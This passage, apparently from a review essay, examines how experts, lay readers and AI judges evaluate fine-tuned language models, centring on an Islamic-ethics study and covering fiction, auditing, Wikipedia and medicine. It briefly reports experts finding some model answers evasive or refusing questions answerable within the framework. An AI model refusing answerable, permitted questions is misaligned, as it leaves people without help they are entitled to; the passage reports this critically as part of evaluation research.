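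*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses these written reasons at more length. The experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and asked whether the technique served the meaning. The study's 131 lay judges mostly wrote about flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow.

The study reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, and the AI text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. These figures count the majority choice of three expert judges for each pair, so they do not contradict the table, which counts individual choices. They also do not independently confirm the table's results, because the two papers appear to describe the same human writers and passages.

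The experts were responding to more than stray words, but their reasons concern how an author renders a scene, and the instructions had already settled most of what the author thinks about it. One task imitated a passage by Ottessa Moshfegh in which the narrator watches a recording of a woman jumping from the World Trade Center. Every writer and model received a summary stating that the narrator feels not only grief but also an unsettling admiration for the woman's beauty and courage. A model could win that comparison without being able to predict that a Moshfegh narrator would feel this way. The equivalent in a test of norms would be to tell the model that the brothers' surplus is unlawful and ask it to write the fatwa.

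Some weeks later the researchers interviewed 21 of the 28 writers, who learned that they had sometimes preferred the AI's text. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to see the point of writing as the process and intention behind it rather than the quality of the result. In some cases they were probably changing their standard because the AI had met it, but people can also sincerely value how a text came about, as the members of r/ChangeMyView did when they learned who had been arguing with them. A blind comparison withholds that information from the judges.

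### Friends as judges

Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that their experiment was not a Turing test, because the experts on Dennett's work could not ask follow-up questions. They assume that the experts would have reliably told Dennett from the model in a proper conversation.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation in conversation, with friends as judges. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, one whom the interrogator knows and one pretending to be that person. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions unrelated to it.

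When friends imitated friends, the interrogators found the real person in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the paper's lead author without fine-tuning a model. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography, and a search program added relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages. The interrogators were 20 friends who had known him for two to 13 years. The researchers hid the AI's part from them until the end, but when asked after the games, six said they had suspected that a player might be an AI.

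In ten rounds the AI competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the interrogators chose the AI seven times. In another 20 rounds it competed with the author himself, and they chose him 13 times. None of these rates is distinguishable from chance, so Wellyanto and colleagues do not conclude that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it is less convincing than the author himself. For significance at the usual 5% level, the interrogators would have needed at least 21 correct answers in the 30 rounds, 9 choices for the AI in the ten against a friend, and 15 for the author in the 20 against him.

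The results also don't show that the interrogators were guessing. For the rounds against the author, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 82%, so his friends might be no better than guessing at recognising him, or they might be quite good. He was also handling two chats at once in those rounds, which may have made his replies less typical of him.

The interviews after the games are more useful than the scores. In the all-human rounds, most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as emojis and typos, and signs of how diligent or outgoing someone was. They rarely mentioned values and preferences. This may be due more to the topics than to how friends recognize each other, since a topic like a stranded elephant doesn't bring out many differences in values. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who know someone well will judge him by what he believes.

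The friends often caught the AI overdoing the author's habits, much as GPT-3 had overused Dennett's phrases. It used too many emojis, repeated one greeting in the same format three times, and used a catchphrase too early in the conversation. Another interrogator called the players incompetent and found it suspicious that one of them let this pass, because the real author "would've pushed back". A list of the author's favourite words would not show how he responds to provocation. The researchers suspect the model let the remark pass because their prompt had told it to stay on topic.

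This system provides little direct evidence about fine-tuning, but Wellyanto and colleagues describe a similar study, the Individual Turing Test, which compared fine-tuned models with systems that look up a person's old messages. The fine-tuned models were better at everyday chat style, while the lookup systems did better on personal opinions and preferences. If that pattern also holds for communities, an identification test built on casual conversation would favour fine-tuned models, because it would test what they do best.

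### From authorship to norms

When enough judges are tested and they cannot pick out the model, the test shows that they found no usable cue in those texts. Passing is fairly difficult when the judges are experts, but it does not show that the model would reach the community's verdict on the next case.

If a model trained on fatwas gives the wrong ruling in one new case out of ten, a ten-question test has about a 35% chance of containing no wrong rulings ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$), leaving even a perfect judge with no errors to catch. When a wrong ruling does appear, a jurist may take it for the view of a colleague she disagrees with. Short answers make errors even harder to catch, because a 60-word answer may end before it reaches a verdict, as the one about free will did.

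Successful identification is just as hard to interpret, because experts may rely on cues like "Dave" and "Jerry". Those names showed that the model did not refer to Dennett's friends the way he does, which has no bearing on whether it could criticise Fodor as he would.

Researchers can find out which kind of cue the judges are using by running the test twice. In the second run, someone who doesn't know who wrote each answer rewrites them all in the same plain prose, keeping the ruling, the conditions and the reasons, and a new panel of jurists tries to identify the model. If the first panel succeeded 90% of the time and the second does no better than guessing, the first was probably relying on style. If the second panel also succeeds, it is recognising the model by what the answers say, and the jurists can point to the sentence that gave it away. The organisers of Collins's test did something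 similar when they removed marks of style from the dialogues.

Where manner is part of the norm, as in a support group, the plain version might hide a reply's coldness. The rewriter may also tidy up a muddled argument without noticing, so a second person should check that each ruling and its reasons have survived. The ruling in every answer is worth recording at the same time, so that researchers can compare the model's verdicts with the members' directly, whether or not anyone guessed who wrote them.

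## Expert comparison of models before and after fine-tuning

An identification test compares a model with a member of the community. Researchers can also compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Experts see each version's answer to the same question and choose the better one without knowing which is which. Both versions have the same original training, so most of what experts dislike about chatbots should count against both. The experts' choices should therefore mainly reflect the effect of the community's data, though that effect may include much besides norms.

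Sencar and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with their Islamic-ethics data and published enough detail for readers to check which conclusions the result supports.

### From principles to training answers

The senior scholars on the project first set out a framework for good answers, which does not fix a position on every question. Under it, an answer should reason from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example and established scholarship where these are relevant, and keep facts, moral judgements and historical observations apart. It should also make clear whether a view has broad consensus, a majority or only a minority behind it. If the sources leave people free to choose, the answer may do the same. If a question assumes a disputed idea of harm or autonomy, the answer may point this out.

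The framework explicitly rules out adding religious references to an answer reached on other grounds. Suppose a model tells the two brothers to put their loan in writing so that they won't quarrel later, and then quotes a verse about honouring agreements. The verse is apt and the advice is sensible, but the answer fails by the framework's standard because the concept of *riba* has not affected its framing, reasoning or conclusion.

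Seven experts, all with doctorates or working towards them, spent about a year turning these principles into training data. They worked in three teams, each led by a scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. They put questions to three models at a time, read the answers side by side and rated each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. For each question they kept, they wrote an answer, revised a model's answer or adapted material from outside sources.

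The result was 2,782 example answers to 2,546 different questions. Theology accounts for 42% of the questions, and the rest cover politics, medicine, gender, law, technology and other subjects. About a fifth of the answers are a model's own words, which the experts accepted unchanged, so the data show what the experts approve of as well as how they write. The answers they rejected went into 5,386 preference pairs. Finally, a language model tidied the grammar and style of the answers and translated them, so every example exists in Arabic and English.

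### Three versions of one model

The team started with a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, which had already been trained further on Arabic and English text. They produced three chat models from it. The baseline had ordinary chat training. The second, the example-trained model, had the same training plus the experts' example answers. The third was also trained on the preference pairs.

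The researchers mixed the experts' data into about 2.94 million general examples rather than adding it in a separate round at the end. It made up only one or two examples in every thousand, depending on whether the two languages are counted separately. This makes it less likely that the model simply learned to talk like a jurist about everything. It also makes the baseline a good comparison, because the experts' data is the only planned difference between the versions.

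After the data were complete, each of the three team leads wrote 50 test questions. Unlike the training questions, these were not chosen because models had failed on them. Six of the 150 closely rephrased a training question, which is too few to matter much. But by embedding similarity, a typical test question was almost as close to its nearest training question as the training questions were to each other (0.45 compared with 0.50, where random pairs score about zero). The test therefore covers new questions on familiar topics and doesn't measure how the model would handle topics the experts had not covered.

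The same three leads judged the answers. For each question, they saw two answers in random order and chose one of four verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, a tie (both are good), or both fail (neither is adequate).

Their written instructions listed six criteria in approximate order of priority:

1. factual correctness
2. consistency with the framework
3. faithfulness to the question
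4. completeness
5. quality of reasoning
6. overall usefulness

The leads had instructions to ignore formatting and not to let minor differences of style decide the outcome. They were not to penalise a legitimate interpretation or favour an answer because it resembled what they would have written. Made-up quotations, references and statistics counted as critical errors that would usually outweigh an answer's merits.

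These instructions are sensible for choosing the better assistant, but they work less well for testing norms because the judge gives one verdict for all six criteria. If the baseline invents a saying of the Prophet and the example-trained model does not, the second model wins on factual correctness, even if both reach the same ruling for the same reasons. The published win rates don't separate such cases from those where the winning answer reasoned better about the norm.

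### What the leads preferred

Each comparison has up to 450 judgements, three for each question. A model's win rate is the number of judgements it won divided by the total, which includes ties and double failures.

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and example-trained | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline and trained on both kinds of data | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
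| Example-trained and trained on both | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The leads preferred the example-trained model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. When they chose a winner, they chose the example-trained model 78% of the time.

The verdicts are also relative, so the example-trained model could beat the baseline with an answer that the leads would still hesitate to give to a member of the public. The leads found neither answer adequate in one of every seven judgements, and one lead did so in 32% of cases.

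To test for statistical significance, Sencar and colleagues reduced the three judgements on each question to one result by majority vote. If two leads preferred the example-trained model and the third called a tie, the question counted for the example-trained model. If all three gave different verdicts, they left the question out. They then calculated how likely the winning model's lead would be if a coin toss had decided each question with a clear winner. The example-trained model's lead over the baseline would very rarely arise by chance (p < .001).

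The vote is necessary because three people reading the same two answers don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. An unusually poor answer from one model may lose three judgements at once. The last row of the table shows how much this matters. The leads preferred the model trained on both kinds of data in 126 judgements and the example-trained model in 94. If someone wrongly treated these 220 judgements as independent, the coin-toss calculation would be

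$$p=\sum_{k=126}^{220}\binom{220}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{220}\approx 0.02,$$

which many researchers would report as a success. The proper test, question by question, gives p = .166.

That result is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that the preference pairs were useless. The vote also discards information, since the three leads gave three different verdicts on a quarter of the questions. But there is a separate reason to expect little from these pairs, which is that in most of them a model could tell the better answer from the worse just from who wrote each one.

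### Whose questions

The overall figure combines results that differed widely between the teams' questions. On the first team's questions, the leads preferred the example-trained model in 80.0% of judgements and the baseline in 6.7%. On the third team's questions, the figures were 40.7% and 16.0%. On the second team's, they were 33.3% and 20.7%, and the difference was not significant (p = .076).

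The training data differed in the same direction. The first team supplied about half of all the training questions, and people had written or revised nearly all of its answers. In the second team's data, 47% of the answers came word for word from existing models, and a model may learn little from answers that other models already give. But the topics also differed. The second team asked mostly about theology, while the first asked more about politics and medicine, where an ordinary chatbot may depart further from the framework. Three teams are too few to separate these explanations.

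*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) found a similar contrast in health advice in African settings. Fine-tuning raised one model's average score for maternal health from 4.07 to 4.27 but lowered another's for vaccination from 4.25 to 4.03. Clinicians had curated about 32% of the maternal data. The vaccination data contained no expert-written material, and about 89% of it came from web pages processed with the help of a language model. The paper names data quality as a likely factor, but the topics and the amount of data also differed.

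In the vaccination comparison, clinicians gave the fine-tuned model and the baseline almost the same overall preference rating (4.16 and 4.14, p = .32), although the fine-tuned model had done worse on individual criteria. An overall preference rating can evidently miss a decline that separate scores reveal.

### How far the leads agreed

With more than two judges, researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa. The calculation starts with the pairs of judges. Three judges form three pairs, so a question scores 1 if all of them give the same verdict, 1/3 if only two do, and 0 if all three differ. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $P_o$. Some of this would occur by chance. If the share of all judgements that fall in category $j$ is $p_j$, two judges who handed out verdicts at random in these proportions would agree with probability $P_e=\sum_j p_j^2$. Kappa is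 the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

For the baseline and the example-trained model, the published value is 0.183. The chance agreement follows from the four shares in the table by simple arithmetic:

$$P_e=0.144^2+0.513^2+0.198^2+0.144^2\approx 0.34.$$

Working backwards gives an observed agreement of $P_o\approx 0.34+0.183\times 0.66\approx 0.46$. Two of the leads therefore had about a 46% chance of giving the same verdict on a typical question, compared with 34% if they had chosen verdicts at random.

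About half of this small surplus comes from the difference between the teams' questions. All three leads strongly favoured the example-trained model on the first team's questions, so they would have agreed on many of those regardless of the individual answers. If the leads had chosen their verdicts at random, but in the proportions observed for each team's questions, they would have agreed about 40% of the time (again, calculated from the published shares). With this as the chance level, kappa falls to about 0.10.

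For the two fine-tuned models, kappa is only 0.036. This value and the number of questions without a majority imply that all three leads gave the same verdict on just 12 of the 150 questions.

Yet each lead, taken alone, preferred the example-trained model to the baseline:

| Judge | Baseline better | Example-trained better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of team 1 | 7.3% | 35.3% | 25.3% | 32.0% |
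| Lead of team 2 | 14.0% | 58.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Lead of team 3 | 22.0% | 60.7% | 12.0% | 5.3% |

A high win rate and a low kappa can occur together because the win rate measures the overall direction of the judgements, while kappa measures whether the judges responded in the same way to the same answers. If each of the three leads judged every question by drawing a slip at random from a bag of 100, with 51 marked "example-trained" and 14 marked "baseline", all three would favour the example-trained model by a wide margin. Kappa would still be close to zero, because their draws would be unrelated to the answers.

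Some of the disagreement is only a difference in strictness. The first lead used "both fail" five or six times as often as the others, and kappa treats a tie and a narrow win as complete disagreement, just as it does two opposite winners. Given how much the shares in the table differ, the highest possible kappa was about 0.59, but the actual value is far below that.

The lead of team 2 also seems to have judged inconsistently. When comparing the baseline with the model trained on both kinds of data, this lead marked 21 questions "both fail". When the same lead compared the baseline with the example-trained model, only one of those 21 questions was marked "both fail" again, and the example-trained model won six. Sencar and colleagues take the difference as a sign that preference training had made some answers worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other 14 questions must have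 ended in a tie or a win for the baseline. Assuming the baseline's answers were the same both times, the lead found those 14 answers inadequate in one comparison and acceptable in the other. Asking judges to repeat some judgements a few weeks later would show how common this is.

Low agreement matters more in a test of norms than in a test of general quality. People can reasonably differ over which of two decent answers is more helpful, but a norm is a shared standard. If the fine-tuned model followed it where the baseline broke it, experts in the tradition should mostly notice this in the same answers. The leads gave one verdict for six criteria, so they may well have agreed about the rulings and disagreed about everything else. To find out, researchers would have to ask experts to judge the rulings, the reasons and their overall preference separately, and calculate kappa for each.

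### Longer answers

Training on the experts' data made the answers much longer. The baseline's answers averaged 152 words (median 151). The example-trained model's averaged 340 (median 260), partly because a few were very long. The example-trained model wrote the longer answer to 79% of the questions.

It was also more likely to win the longer its answer was compared with the other. Among judgements with a winner, the correlation between the difference in length and the outcome was 0.355, so length accounts for about 13% of the variation in which model won.

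The 13% figure could overstate or understate the influence of length. A longer answer may win because of what it contains. For example, an answer about the brothers' loan might use its extra words to explain that an unrequested gift is different from an agreed increase, and a jurist would rightly prefer it. The figure would be too low if the leads favored almost any answer that looked thorough. The example-trained model would then benefit on most questions, but the correlation would reflect only the part of that benefit that grew with each extra hundred words.

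Sencar and colleagues reply that the framework requires context and an account of scholarly disagreement, which make answers longer, so the extra length would be partly an intended result of the training. They also argue that the rubric prioritises completeness and quality of reasoning, although these come fourth and fifth among its six criteria. They point out that the two fine-tuned models wrote answers of nearly equal average length, so length can't explain the small difference between them. They accept that they cannot rule out an independent effect of wordiness on the comparison with the baseline.

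The first reply is reasonable, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If good answers under the framework are long, then a model that has learned only to write long, careful-looking answers will resemble one that has learned the framework. The first model could write 340 words on the loan, including a paragraph on the virtue of helping one's family and another on how scholars differ, and still allow the surplus.

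Some inexpensive checks would help. One is to look only at the fifth of questions where the example-trained model's answer was no longer than the baseline's. Another is to give the baseline a prompt that describes the framework and asks for about 300 words. A more expensive check is to train another copy of the model on 2,782 equally long and careful answers from outside the tradition. If the leads preferred that copy to the baseline almost as often, they would mostly have been rewarding care and length. (A more direct approach is to vary the wording and the content of the answers separately.)

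### Judges who wrote the standard

The three leads who judged the results had also developed the framework, supervised the training answers and written the test questions. Outside a small specialised field, this would be an obvious conflict of interest. The researchers hid which model had written each answer, randomised the order, and had every lead judge the answers to all 150 questions.

All three leads treated their own questions differently from the others', but not in a consistent direction. Across the three comparisons, the lead of team 1 chose a fine-tuned model more often on their own questions (50.0% of judgements) than on the others' (20.7%). The leads of teams 2 and 3 did so less often on their own questions (45.0% and 47.3%) than on the others' (61.9% and 65.3%).

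On team 1's questions, the team's own lead preferred the example-trained model to the baseline in 64% of cases, while the other two leads preferred it in 94% and 82%. Team 1's lead preferred it least often, so favouritism towards his or her own questions is unlikely to explain that lead's figures, even though they look suspicious on their own.

However, the check can't detect a bias that all three leads share. They had spent a year producing or approving the kind of answer the new models had learned to give. The leads knew from their instructions which three versions were being compared, but not which version had written each answer. When one answer was twice as long as the other and carefully separated consensus from minority opinion, a lead could probably guess which version had written it. Asking the leads to guess after each verdict would have shown how well the test was blinded.

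Still, the leads wrote the framework that the model was meant to follow, so nobody knows better what it requires. A jurist unfamiliar with it might mark an answer down for departing from a view that the framework deliberately leaves open. The leads' preference is therefore decent evidence that the model moved towards what they wanted. The researchers would need judges who had no part in the project to claim that it had moved towards the norms of Islamic scholarship more widely, and they acknowledge that a different group of experts might reach different judgements on some questions.

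### Not more knowledge

The improvement does not seem to come from greater knowledge of Islam. On PalmX Islamic, a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, the baseline scored 74.21% and both fine-tuned models scored 74.01%. On the companion test of Arab culture, scores rose only slightly, from 58.05% for the baseline to 58.80% for the model trained on the examples and 59.10% for the model trained on both kinds of data.

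This fits the idea that a model often already has the necessary knowledge and fine-tuning changes how the model uses it. It also fits the possibility that the training changed only the presentation. The result does show that a knowledge test would have missed the change the experts saw.

In their notes on inadequate answers, the leads described some as evasive. These were fluent and contained no factual errors, but they listed perspectives without addressing the moral question, or refused questions that could be answered within the framework. Others described a disagreement among scholars at length where the framework supported a clear assessment. This looks like a habit that a model could easily pick up from the training data, because the experts wanted answers to acknowledge legitimate disagreement, and a model can learn the phrases for doing so without learning which questions are disputed.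 Some answers made the opposite mistake and expressed certainty about matters on which the schools differ.

Other answers had an Islamic framing that the question didn't call for. If someone asks how to split a restaurant bill with his brother, and the model replies with the conditions of a valid contract, it has learned the community's terms but not when to use them. In some answers, the model also wrote in the first person as a believer when it should have described a religious position. Experts who write that way are believers themselves, but a model that does so has copied a feature of their style that doesn't fit the framework.

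Counts of these failures for each model would be strong evidence on the difference between wording and reasoning, but the researchers give none and do not attribute the failures to a particular part of the training. The experts' data may have fixed the evasive answers if those came mostly from the baseline, and it probably caused the needless Islamic framing if that came mostly from the fine-tuned models. A table of each kind of failure for each version would have been better evidence about norms than the win rate is.

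### Auditors' procedures

A second professional case comes from accounting, though without human experts as judges. Noro (2025), in *Multi-perspective Analysis of Large Language Model Domain Specialization*, used published reports in which Japanese auditors describe the most demanding issues in a company's accounts and the steps they took to check them. A model received the description of an issue and had to propose the steps.

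Noro compared two ways of teaching three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One was fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, using a pool of 8,350 issues. The other was in-context learning, which left the model unchanged and put one to twenty worked examples in its prompt. The test set had 607 other issues. AI judges scored the proposed steps from 1 to 5 on criteria including specificity (whether the steps were precise and reflected the company's situation) and relevance (whether they addressed the issue).

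Relevance is close to professional judgement. The judges' instructions give the example of a company that may have recorded its month-end sales in the wrong period. An auditor can address this risk by comparing the recorded date with the date on the customer's acceptance document. Comparing the amounts instead is also normal audit work and is described in nearly the same words, but it doesn't address this risk.

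In all three models, fine-tuning improved relevance more than the examples did, while the examples improved specificity more. The gain in relevance varied by type of issue. For steps on falling asset values and future cash flows, the judges' deductions dropped from a weighted count of 120 for the unadapted models to 77 with examples and 30 with fine-tuning. For steps on the timing and existence of revenue, which includes the month-end problem, deductions rose from 102 to 116 with fine-tuning. The models had apparently learned to choose suitable checks for some kinds of issue but not others.

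The specificity score depends heavily on vocabulary. The Qwen2 model scored 4.74 with the twenty most similar examples in its prompt and 4.49 without any. When Noro replaced the examples with only their nouns, in random order, the model still scored 4.66. The nouns alone therefore produced about 70% of the gain, presumably because they named the accounts and documents that a specific procedure would mention. Pairing the issues in the examples with the wrong procedures didn't lower the score.

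The study also applied the method to answers from Brazilian dairy specialists and from physicians on a Chinese health site. There, fine-tuning lowered both scores. Noro attributes the dairy result to the quality of the training answers, and thinks the health site may have offered the models little to learn, possibly because its public answers were already in their original training data. The scores of the professionals' own answers suggest another way to read both results. These are the figures for Qwen2:

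| Field and score | Original model | Twenty examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Professionals' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing, specificity | 4.49 | 4.74 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Auditing, relevance | 4.09 | 4.65 | 4.67 | 4.81 |
| Dairy farming, specificity | 4.26 | 4.59 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Dairy farming, relevance | 4.32 | 4.56 | 3.61 | 3.52 |
| Health, specificity | 4.81 | 4.82 | 3.06 | 3.02 |
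| Health, relevance | 4.55 | 4.58 | 3.47 | 3.64 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model's score was closer to the professionals' than the original model's was. In dairy farming and health, this meant a lower score, because the AI judges preferred an ordinary chatbot's answer to that of a dairy specialist or a physician. Even in auditing, the model with examples in its prompt scored higher than the real auditors on specificity. At least on these two scores, fine-tuning made the model more like the people it was learning from, although someone who saw only the first three columns would conclude that it had failed in two of the three fields.

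The professionals' answers may in fact be worse. A physician answering strangers online is often in a hurry, and a community's usual practice can fall short of its own standards. But comparing two versions of a model can't show whether the answer judged better is also closer to the community's own, whether the judges are machines or scholars. To test that, the judges also need to see an unlabelled answer from a community member. In the Islamic-ethics test, one of the four experts who weren't judges could have written it. If the leads had regularly preferred the model's 340-word answers to a colleague's correct 80-word rulings, the most likely reason for the model's win over the baseline would also be that its answers were fuller.

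## Experts compared with lay readers and AI judges

To save money, researchers often replace experts with paid members of the public or with another language model. Noro's AI judges, for example, scored ordinary chatbots' answers above those of practising physicians and dairy specialists, but members of those professions might have judged the same answers differently. Measuring what is lost requires giving experts and their substitutes the same material. In the fiction experiments, general readers were content with prompted imitations that trained writers mostly rejected, so the choice of judge can determine the result.

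### Neutrality according to readers and editors

Wikipedia has a public, written norm for its editors, the neutral point of view policy. Among other things, editors should not state opinions as facts and should prefer non-judgemental language. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply the policy, using sentences that editors had marked as biased between 2004 and 2019, together with the editors' corrections. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium, all now obsolete, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

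The models first had to say whether a sentence was biased or neutral. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the text of the policy or ten examples of editors' decisions to the prompt did not significantly change any model's accuracy. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called too many sentences biased (83%), while Mistral Medium called too many neutral.

The models did best on sentences with an obviously subjective word, but relying on such words sometimes misled them. An editor also has to notice whose opinion the word expresses. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 objected that "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as a fact, although the sentence attributed it to the advertisement.

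GPT-4 then rewrote 200 biased sentences under four different prompts. On average, it removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it removed. Excluding common function words, the editors changed about four words per sentence and GPT-4 about 14. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In a sentence about a language of Java, the editor removed "unfortunately", while GPT-4 also reworked much of the rest. In another, one version of GPT-4 kept the praise by replacing "noted" before a photographer's name with a phrase saying he was widely recognised for his contributions.

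147 American crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) compared GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' own, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-4's more neutral in 70% of cases and more fluent in 61%.

Lay readers preferred the model's rewrites to the editors' on neutrality, the quality the policy is about, although the two sets of rewrites differed widely. A developer who relied on these ratings would conclude that GPT-4 applied the policy better than Wikipedia's editors do. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the model's extra improvements in grammar and style influenced the readers. The crowdworkers had practised on three sentences, of which the typical participant got two right. Nobody asked them whether a change was necessary, which might well matter to an editor who must check 14 altered words instead of four.

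The study's conclusion is limited because no editor rated GPT-4's versions, and editors might have welcomed some of them. Crowdworkers gave all the ratings, and the editors' past edits served as the standard. A single editor made each correction, and some corrections were poor. One article said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions, and the editor changed this to "treats", which is even more confident. One GPT-4 version used "claims to treat", which seems closer to the policy. The 37% therefore measures agreement with a single editor's correction in each case, and another editor might also have scored low on it. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that a panel of editors would have been the ideal comparison.

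Later work has not filled the gap. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tests newer methods for neutral rewriting, but a single AI judge gives all the scores. The test also automatically fails any rewrite more than 98% identical to the original, to stop a model from passing by copying, but this could fail an editor who corrects one short word in a long sentence. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) interviewed editors, who said that models' text often violates the policies on neutrality, sources and original research, and that they revised it heavily before using it. This suggests that editors are harder to please than crowdworkers, but they were describing their general experience and did not compare texts blind.

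### A consistent judge and an accurate one

Researchers can easily check whether an AI judge gives the same score twice, but this doesn't show whether experts would give that score. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave very similar scores each time, but those scores correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent current models' scores are from run to run and how closely they match an expert panel's. The models scored 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one model played the counsellor and another played a client worried about work. The scoring standard came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead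 of giving advice.

Six sessions came from GPT-4 Turbo with a minimal instruction. Six came from the same model with a structured prompt, which required it, among other things, to give two reflections on the client's words before asking each question. The other six came from Claude 3 Opus with the structured prompt. Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was made, and each session received eight to ten ratings. Four AI judges (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) then scored every session three times.

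The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than from the judge or the run. It was between .90 and .95 for the AI judges' scores on partnership, which is how far the counsellor treats the client as an equal. But GPT-5.5's partnership scores were about three-quarters of a point higher than the experts'. For overall quality, all four judges' scores were too high, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average.

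Generosity alone would do little harm in a comparison of two models, because it would raise both scores. The more serious problem appears when the two sets of GPT-4 Turbo sessions are compared:

| Judge | Overall, minimal instruction | Overall, structured prompt | Partnership, minimal instruction | Partnership, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
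| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

The experts rated the structured sessions 0.83 higher overall. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated them almost half a point lower, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two versions almost the same. A researcher who relied on GPT-5.5's overall score would have picked the wrong version. However, all four AI judges agreed with the experts about which sessions were better on partnership, empathy, and how well the counsellor brought out the client's reasons for change.

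The judges' explanations suggest why the overall scores were wrong. The AI judges often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan. The experts complained that the counsellor was directive and reflected the client's feelings only shallowly. In motivational interviewing, quick progress towards a plan can be a fault, because the client may not have decided to change.

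With six sessions per version, the exact differences are uncertain. The blinding was also imperfect because each name the experts saw (Moon, Star or Sun) always stood for the same version, so an expert who rated several sets could carry an opinion from one to the next. That might have widened the gap between the versions in the experts' scores, but it can hardly explain why two AI judges preferred the opposite version.

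### AI judges and physicians

Medicine has the most evidence on AI judges, and the results vary with the task. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from text and noted whether a model had changed its answer. An experienced clinician checked this work and found that at least 95% of what the judge had marked was correct. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) finds agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on such structured tasks and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, AI judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which covers 134 studies, reports moderate to strong agreement in many settings, with large differences between tasks, scoring sheets and models.

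Judging whether an answer follows a community's norms is much closer to complex reasoning than to extraction. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement using 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. A group of 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They saw two unlabelled answers at a time to a question from their own specialty and compared them separately on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

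The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but often ranked the other systems differently. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Four systems form six pairs, so there are 30 orderings in all. If there were no ties, Gemini reproduced 22 of the physicians' 30 orderings, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 only 12, which is fewer than the 15 expected from guessing.

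GPT-5.5 did so badly largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on every criterion. Tau may be too harsh a measure for the other two judges, because reversing two nearly equal systems lowers tau as much as reversing the best and the worst, and the physicians barely separated Claude from Gemini on accuracy. The researchers also allowed the AI judges only minimal reasoning before they answered. More reasoning might have helped, although the counselling study used the maximum settings and still found large discrepancies.

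Self-preference matters for tests of fine-tuning even when the judge isn't one of the models under test. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions later work that links the bias to how familiar a text is, as well as to which model wrote it. An AI judge would find a baseline model's ordinary chatbot prose familiar, while a model fine-tuned on writing by jurists or physicians writes less like a chatbot. The bias would then count against the fine-tuned model because its training had worked. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that such a bias can distort a comparison of models even when the judge seems to agree well with people overall.

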